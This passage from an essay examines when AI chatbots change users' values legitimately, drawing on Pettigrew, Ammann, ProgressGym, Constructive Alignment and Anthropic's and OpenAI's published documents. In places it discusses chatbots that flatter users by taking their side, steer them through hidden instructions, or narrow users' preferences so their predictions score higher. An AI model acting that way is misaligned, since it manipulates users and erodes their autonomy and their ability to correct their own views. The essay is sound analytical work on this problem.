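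Keeping Graham as he is would also be an intervention. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an assistant anchored to someone's present values may prevent experiences that change what that person cares about, such as becoming a parent. They draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who studies such experiences. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor hold back legitimate ones. A change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are better.

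Developers can't avoid this question by following users' current answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that a legitimate change in people's moral preferences might call for weighting their answers differently in training, while random fluctuation calls for methods that tolerate noise. To choose between these approaches, developers have to know why the answers changed.

### Being glad afterwards

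One test is to ask the person later whether the change was for the better. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a version of this test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, for instance by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. They consider a nudge acceptable if the people it influenced would judge themselves better off for it, given all the facts, plenty of time and no lapses in reasoning.

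A change in someone's values can cause them to approve of that change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him to adopt a child. He had been against adopting because he placed more value on his friends and his work at a club for disabled adults. Then he comes to love the child, and when the government reveals its methods, he is glad it used them. The nudge passes the test of later approval, although it hardly respects his autonomy. Asking which preferences he would prefer to have doesn't help either, because he will now want to be the sort of person who wants to be a parent.

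Asking for the person's approval both before and after the change would rule out that case. But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes someone who slightly prefers having a child to not having one, and who would still prefer it after becoming a parent. As a parent, though, they would value either life much less than they do now. They would approve of having the child at both times, yet they would have been much better off without one.

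Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of selves who exist at different times and have different values. He wrote a book on the idea after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. Whichever self is making the decision acts for all of them. It should average their values, giving each at least some weight unless it finds that self's values morally abhorrent. In his worked examples, the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter:

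| Case | Life with a child, valued now | The same life, valued after adopting | Weighted average | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

A nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after. A government could therefore nudge the happy parent towards adoption, but not the unhappy one.

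This handles both cases, but it could be too lenient on a persuasive AI. In the happy parent's case, the future self is so enthusiastic that the average favours adoption as soon as that self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. A chatbot that could make people passionate enough about a new cause would nearly always pass. Real-time reward in the formal models has a similar weakness, since the more generous later scores determine the result there too.

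The weights are also hard to discover, and many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. In that case, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would have set the weights in its favour. Without that evidence, he argues, a government that shapes its citizens' ends is abusing its power. He suggests that the same objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A company whose chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people might fit that description.

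### Taking part in the change

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann calls a change in someone's values illegitimate when something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. By this standard, Graham's change is legitimate if he asks about depression because he suspects he has misjudged his brother, tests the answers against what he sees at home, and can drop the subject or ask someone else. It is illegitimate if the chatbot plays on his guilt for weeks without his realizing. Because the standard concerns how the change happens, nobody has to decide first whether his new view is right.

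She applies this to systems that predict what people want. These systems can become more accurate by learning about people or by making them easier to predict. Her example is an assistant that improves its record by narrowing its owner's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. Something similar could happen with advice. Suppose Leila wants sympathy on six nights out of ten and candour on the other four. A chatbot that always offers sympathy gives her what she wants 60% of the time. If months of sympathy leave her wanting it nine nights out of ten, that figure rises to 90% without the chatbot learning anything about her.

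A commenter on the essay objected that most recommender systems pick whatever a person is most likely to click on now. They don't plan to make anyone predictable, and clickbait may make people less predictable. Narrower tastes can be an accidental side effect. Even a system with an incentive to change people, like those in the formal models, would push them towards whatever earned the most reward, which isn't necessarily predictability. The commenter added that even an entirely benevolent company would still have to specify which changes are legitimate.

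Ammann largely agreed, and said that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the commercial setting in which firms use it. The objection weakens her claim about the direction in which people change, but not her complaint that they have little part in the process.

A harder problem for this criterion is that people acquire many of their values without directing the process. Children learn fairness before they can question it, and Pettigrew mentions that people who join the police nearly always take on the more conformist values of their colleagues. If legitimacy requires a deliberate search, most of anyone's values are illegitimate, but if it requires only some participation, typing messages to a chatbot may be enough. The criterion works better as a matter of degree, and it gives developers practical things to check, such as whether users can find out what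 influenced them and whether they still hear other views.

### Values of one's own

When Sharma and colleagues rate conversations, they ask whether a user's value judgements still reflect the user's "authentic values". Under their instructions, it counts as distortion if a chatbot gives confident moral evaluations and the user adopts them without thinking critically about them. That describes fairly well what would go wrong if Leila started calling Tom toxic because a chatbot had.

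It is less clear which of Leila's values are authentic. Some philosophers distinguish the preferences of a person's true self from those with another source, such as a gambler's wish to raise the stakes once he sits down at the table. The distinction is plausible for temptation, because the wish soon passes and the gambler regrets it. It is harder to apply to a lasting change, because the person doesn't return to her earlier values. Mediation theorists also doubt that there is an unmediated self to return to. For example, Leila's ideas about friendship came from books, television and other people's phone calls long before she used a chatbot.

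A user's existing values may also deserve little protection. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want, including their preferences about work, care and obedience. If inequality has led a woman to always put her husband's wishes first, an assistant that protects her existing values preserves an effect of that inequality.

A defender of authenticity could drop the requirement that values be free of outside influence and ask instead whether a new judgement fits the other things a person cares about. Graham may always have believed in being kind to the sick, without thinking of his brother as sick. His change of mind would then be authentic even though a chatbot prompted it. But this test counts against changes that overturn a person's whole outlook, as a slave owner's conversion to abolitionism may have done.

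For Verbeek, freedom means taking a stand towards an influence that nobody escapes, so he doesn't need to search for an inner self. Leila could learn that her chatbot often talks about boundaries, ask it to argue Tom's side, and take some questions to her sister instead. This is probably the most realistic ideal for adults who are going to use chatbots anyway. But she can't take a stand towards an influence she doesn't notice, and participants in the earlier experiments often didn't notice it. She is also less able to detect a slant from her own conversations than the company, which can study millions.

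### Who decides what counts as progress

All these criteria could approve of someone moving from sympathy for the sick to contempt for them, provided the change happened in the right way. Some researchers want alignment to also consider which values people end up with. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI trained on present opinion will preserve present moral mistakes, and could obstruct moral progress like the abolition of slavery.

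ProgressGym uses language models trained on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to represent the people of that time. It scores each model on 19 aspects of morality and worldview, then tests alignment methods on three tasks: keeping up with values as they change over the centuries, predicting how they will change, and handling a feedback loop in which the simulated people also learn from the AI. Neither following the latest values nor extrapolating from the trend consistently did best, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

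The researchers describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress. Yet on the last two tasks, an AI scores higher the closer it or its simulated users come to the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. If a society became crueller over a hundred years, an AI that anticipated the cruelty would score well. The texts are also overwhelmingly in English, and the researchers acknowledge that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

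Another proposed route is for AI to help people reason about moral philosophy instead of extrapolating from historical trends. This might produce new moral concepts, which extrapolation can't do. People would still have to judge the arguments using the values they already have.

### Constructive Alignment and its five conditions

Kanwal and Tran try to combine several of these ideas in an approach they call Constructive Alignment. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. At midnight Leila wants to win the argument. Her practical goal is to get an apology, she thinks of herself as a loyal friend, and she values care for others. A chatbot can help her win the argument at the expense of the other three.

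They treat alignment as a control problem in which the system's actions steer the user's beliefs and preferences over time. They judge the whole trajectory of these changes, not each reply by itself. They also separate what the AI does from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options or asks for feedback, because designers and institutions choose that design. The system should try to improve the user's well-being, but only along trajectories that meet five conditions.

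| Condition | What it requires | How researchers might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers support one another instead of staying in conflict | Compare what each layer would have the person do |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person wouldn't prefer a readily available alternative | Dissatisfaction, judged by their values at the end |
| Bounded influence | The system doesn't shift preferences too far or too fast | Distance from where they would be under a comparison policy |
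| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow | Errors in probabilities or forecasts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what the person wants, the system keeps their options open | How strongly their actions affect what happens next |

Epistemic integrity looks like the easiest condition to measure. Suppose Leila thinks there is a 40% chance that Tom had a serious reason for cancelling, and he did, because his father was in hospital. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, squares the distance between her estimate and the truth, giving (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a conversation about disregard lowers her estimate to 10%, the error rises to 0.81. A developer could run such tests on invented quarrels where the facts are known. But the condition covers only factual error, and Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreement.

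Inner coherence is too easy to satisfy. Leila can end the conflict between her anger and her loyalty by ringing Tom or by ceasing to care about loyalty, and either would reduce the measured disagreement between layers. Reflective endorsement relies on the values she ends up with, so it has the problem Pettigrew identified in the test of being glad afterwards. The other conditions would have to catch the cases it misses.

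How much a chatbot may influence someone under a bounded-influence rule depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the baseline for Graham is being left alone, every step away from his old view uses up some of the permitted influence, but if it is a conversation with a good doctor, the chatbot could change him a great deal and stay within the limit. Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Choosing the baseline therefore already involves much of the moral judgement.

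The formula also has some odd consequences. It adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change counts for more than a brief one. If a good argument permanently raises the weight Graham gives to care by 0.1, it uses 5 units over 50 weeks. A manipulative push of 0.5 that wears off after a week uses only 0.5. A second limit caps the distance at any one moment, which could block the push. Kanwal and Tran intend this cap to limit the speed of change, but a person could still reach it in a single step. Because the formula compares average preferences, a chatbot equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions could appear to have no influence.

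Better formulas could fix most of this, and Kanwal and Tran present theirs as a starting point. They leave open how to separate the layers, how to measure distances and how much change to permit. Even asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. So researchers can measure parts of the scheme today, but nobody could yet use it to certify a chatbot. Its most usable proposal is that safeguards should grow with a system's influence, so a companion that remembers its user for years would face stricter requirements than a spelling checker.

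### What designers can do

In the survey for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI systems that advance a position and try to influence people. Many wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, with some complaining of a Western or Eurocentric viewpoint and some of a "woke/liberal" one.

Forbidding recommendations in the prompt addresses the first concern, but the thinking-partner experiment suggests that it doesn't remove influence. In Socratic questioning, the chatbot mostly asks questions and leaves more of the work to the user, but its choice of questions still affects what the user thinks about. "Have you told Tom how hurt you were?" directs Leila's attention to her own feelings, while "Do you know why he cancelled?" directs it to Tom's circumstances. The method seems most promising when the questions prompt her to find out something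 the chatbot can't know.

Showing several moral views would expose Graham to considerations that a single answer might omit, but someone still has to choose the views and put them in order. Pettigrew cites experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people tended to favour the first salesperson, team or product they encountered. If moral views work the same way, a chatbot that always begins with individual rights would give that view an advantage. Developers could randomize the order, but they would still have to decide which views to leave out.

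Disclosure helps most when it tells people something they can act on, which may be why Orchinik and Rand's warning worked better than the AI labels in Cheng's experiments. A useful notice for an ordinary chatbot might tell people that the chatbot's answers about friendships tend to dwell on the user's own needs, but the company would first have to check that they do.

A developer could check whether a new version of its AI changes users' values by randomly assigning volunteers to the old or new version and measuring their values before and after several weeks of use. The trial would show how the new version shifts people's values, but not whether the shift is legitimate. Benchmarks are easier to run because they need no volunteers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a simulated user states a very unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, and faces a choice between it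 and an ordinary benefit such as money. These tests check whether the assistant respects the stated value. But most people who ask about a quarrel haven't stated their values so plainly, and one exchange can't reveal a gradual change.

Users could also have more control during the conversation. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation, and then to design ways of dealing with them. The participants proposed sliders for adjusting the model and maps for understanding it, and some wanted the option of not using it. They had mostly experienced the problems as unexpected answers or social breakdowns, and seldom as abstract ethical violations. That suggests a limit to user control, since Leila wouldn't record a slanted answer that seemed natural to her.

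### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favors good values and judgement over strict rules for its Claude models. By good values the company means "genuine care and ethical motivation" and the practical wisdom to apply them, and it says it has no fixed set of correct values in mind. It acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder for others to evaluate. In its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, the company says it wants Claude to act well under moral uncertainty and disagreement. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign, according to the constitution, if Claude is influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

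Anthropic's constitution lists people's autonomy and right to self-determination among the values Claude should weigh. A commentary in Lawfare (2026) calls this outlook aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it makes the autonomous individual the basic unit of moral concern. Respect for autonomy is supposed to protect users from having someone else's values pressed on them, but for a user who thinks family duty comes first, autonomy may itself be one of those values. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic says the constitution will evolve, so the standard can change with the company's thinking.

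OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, to describe the significant views on contested questions fairly, and to avoid flattery. A rule against agendas would cover a chatbot that secretly argues for one moral theory, but it doesn't obviously cover a shift like the one in the thinking-partner study, where nobody had an agenda. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and only tests can show how closely the models follow them.

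### Three chatbots, different verdicts

The experiments described earlier provide three cases. Lyu's chatbots argued for a single moral theory. Rahman's thinking partners made no recommendations but still briefly shifted users towards personal goals. Cheng's agreeable advisers took the user's side.

| Criterion | One moral theory | Neutral thinking partner | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad afterwards | Probably passes, since users now judge partly by the theory | Hard to apply, because the shift fades so quickly | Passes easily, as users like it and would return |
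| Taking part in the change | Passes if users choose it and know its position | Mixed: users lead, but can't see the slant | Doubtful, because it rarely raises the other side |
| Authentic values | Fails if users simply adopt its verdicts | Mostly passes, since users draw their own conclusions | Appears to pass, because it repeats their own view |
| Shaping one's relation to the influence | Easiest, if it is open about its position | Hardest, because nobody has announced a position | Possible for users who know that it flatters |
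| Moral progress | Depends on whether the theory is right | Depends on whether users had neglected themselves | Depends on who was at fault |

The criteria conflict most over the agreeable adviser. It does best on the test of whether the user is glad afterwards, which is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. It also seems to respect authenticity, because the opinion it strengthens was the user's own. The objection is that it can leave her without the information she would need to change her mind. If she hears little about her brother's side of a quarrel, she is less likely to notice that she wronged him, and she may never regret what she didn't notice. An adviser that supported her and also described his side would be much easier to defend.

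The chatbot with one moral theory could be the most legitimate of the three, even though it looks the most objectionable. A student who picks a utilitarian tutor from a menu, knows what it will argue and can switch to a deontological one is doing something similar to reading a philosopher. If a general assistant gave her the same replies under hidden instructions, she would lack the information she needs to resist them. A test based only on how far her values moved couldn't distinguish the two cases.

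Users of the neutral thinking partner chose their own questions and reached their own conclusions, which is most of what Ammann and Verbeek could ask of them. But they couldn't allow for a slant that nobody had told them about. The thinking partner's makers may not have known about the slant either. That would make them less culpable, but it wouldn't make the shift any more the users' own doing. Once a company has measured such a slant, it can tell users or change the prompt. If it does neither, it has to justify leaving the slant in place.
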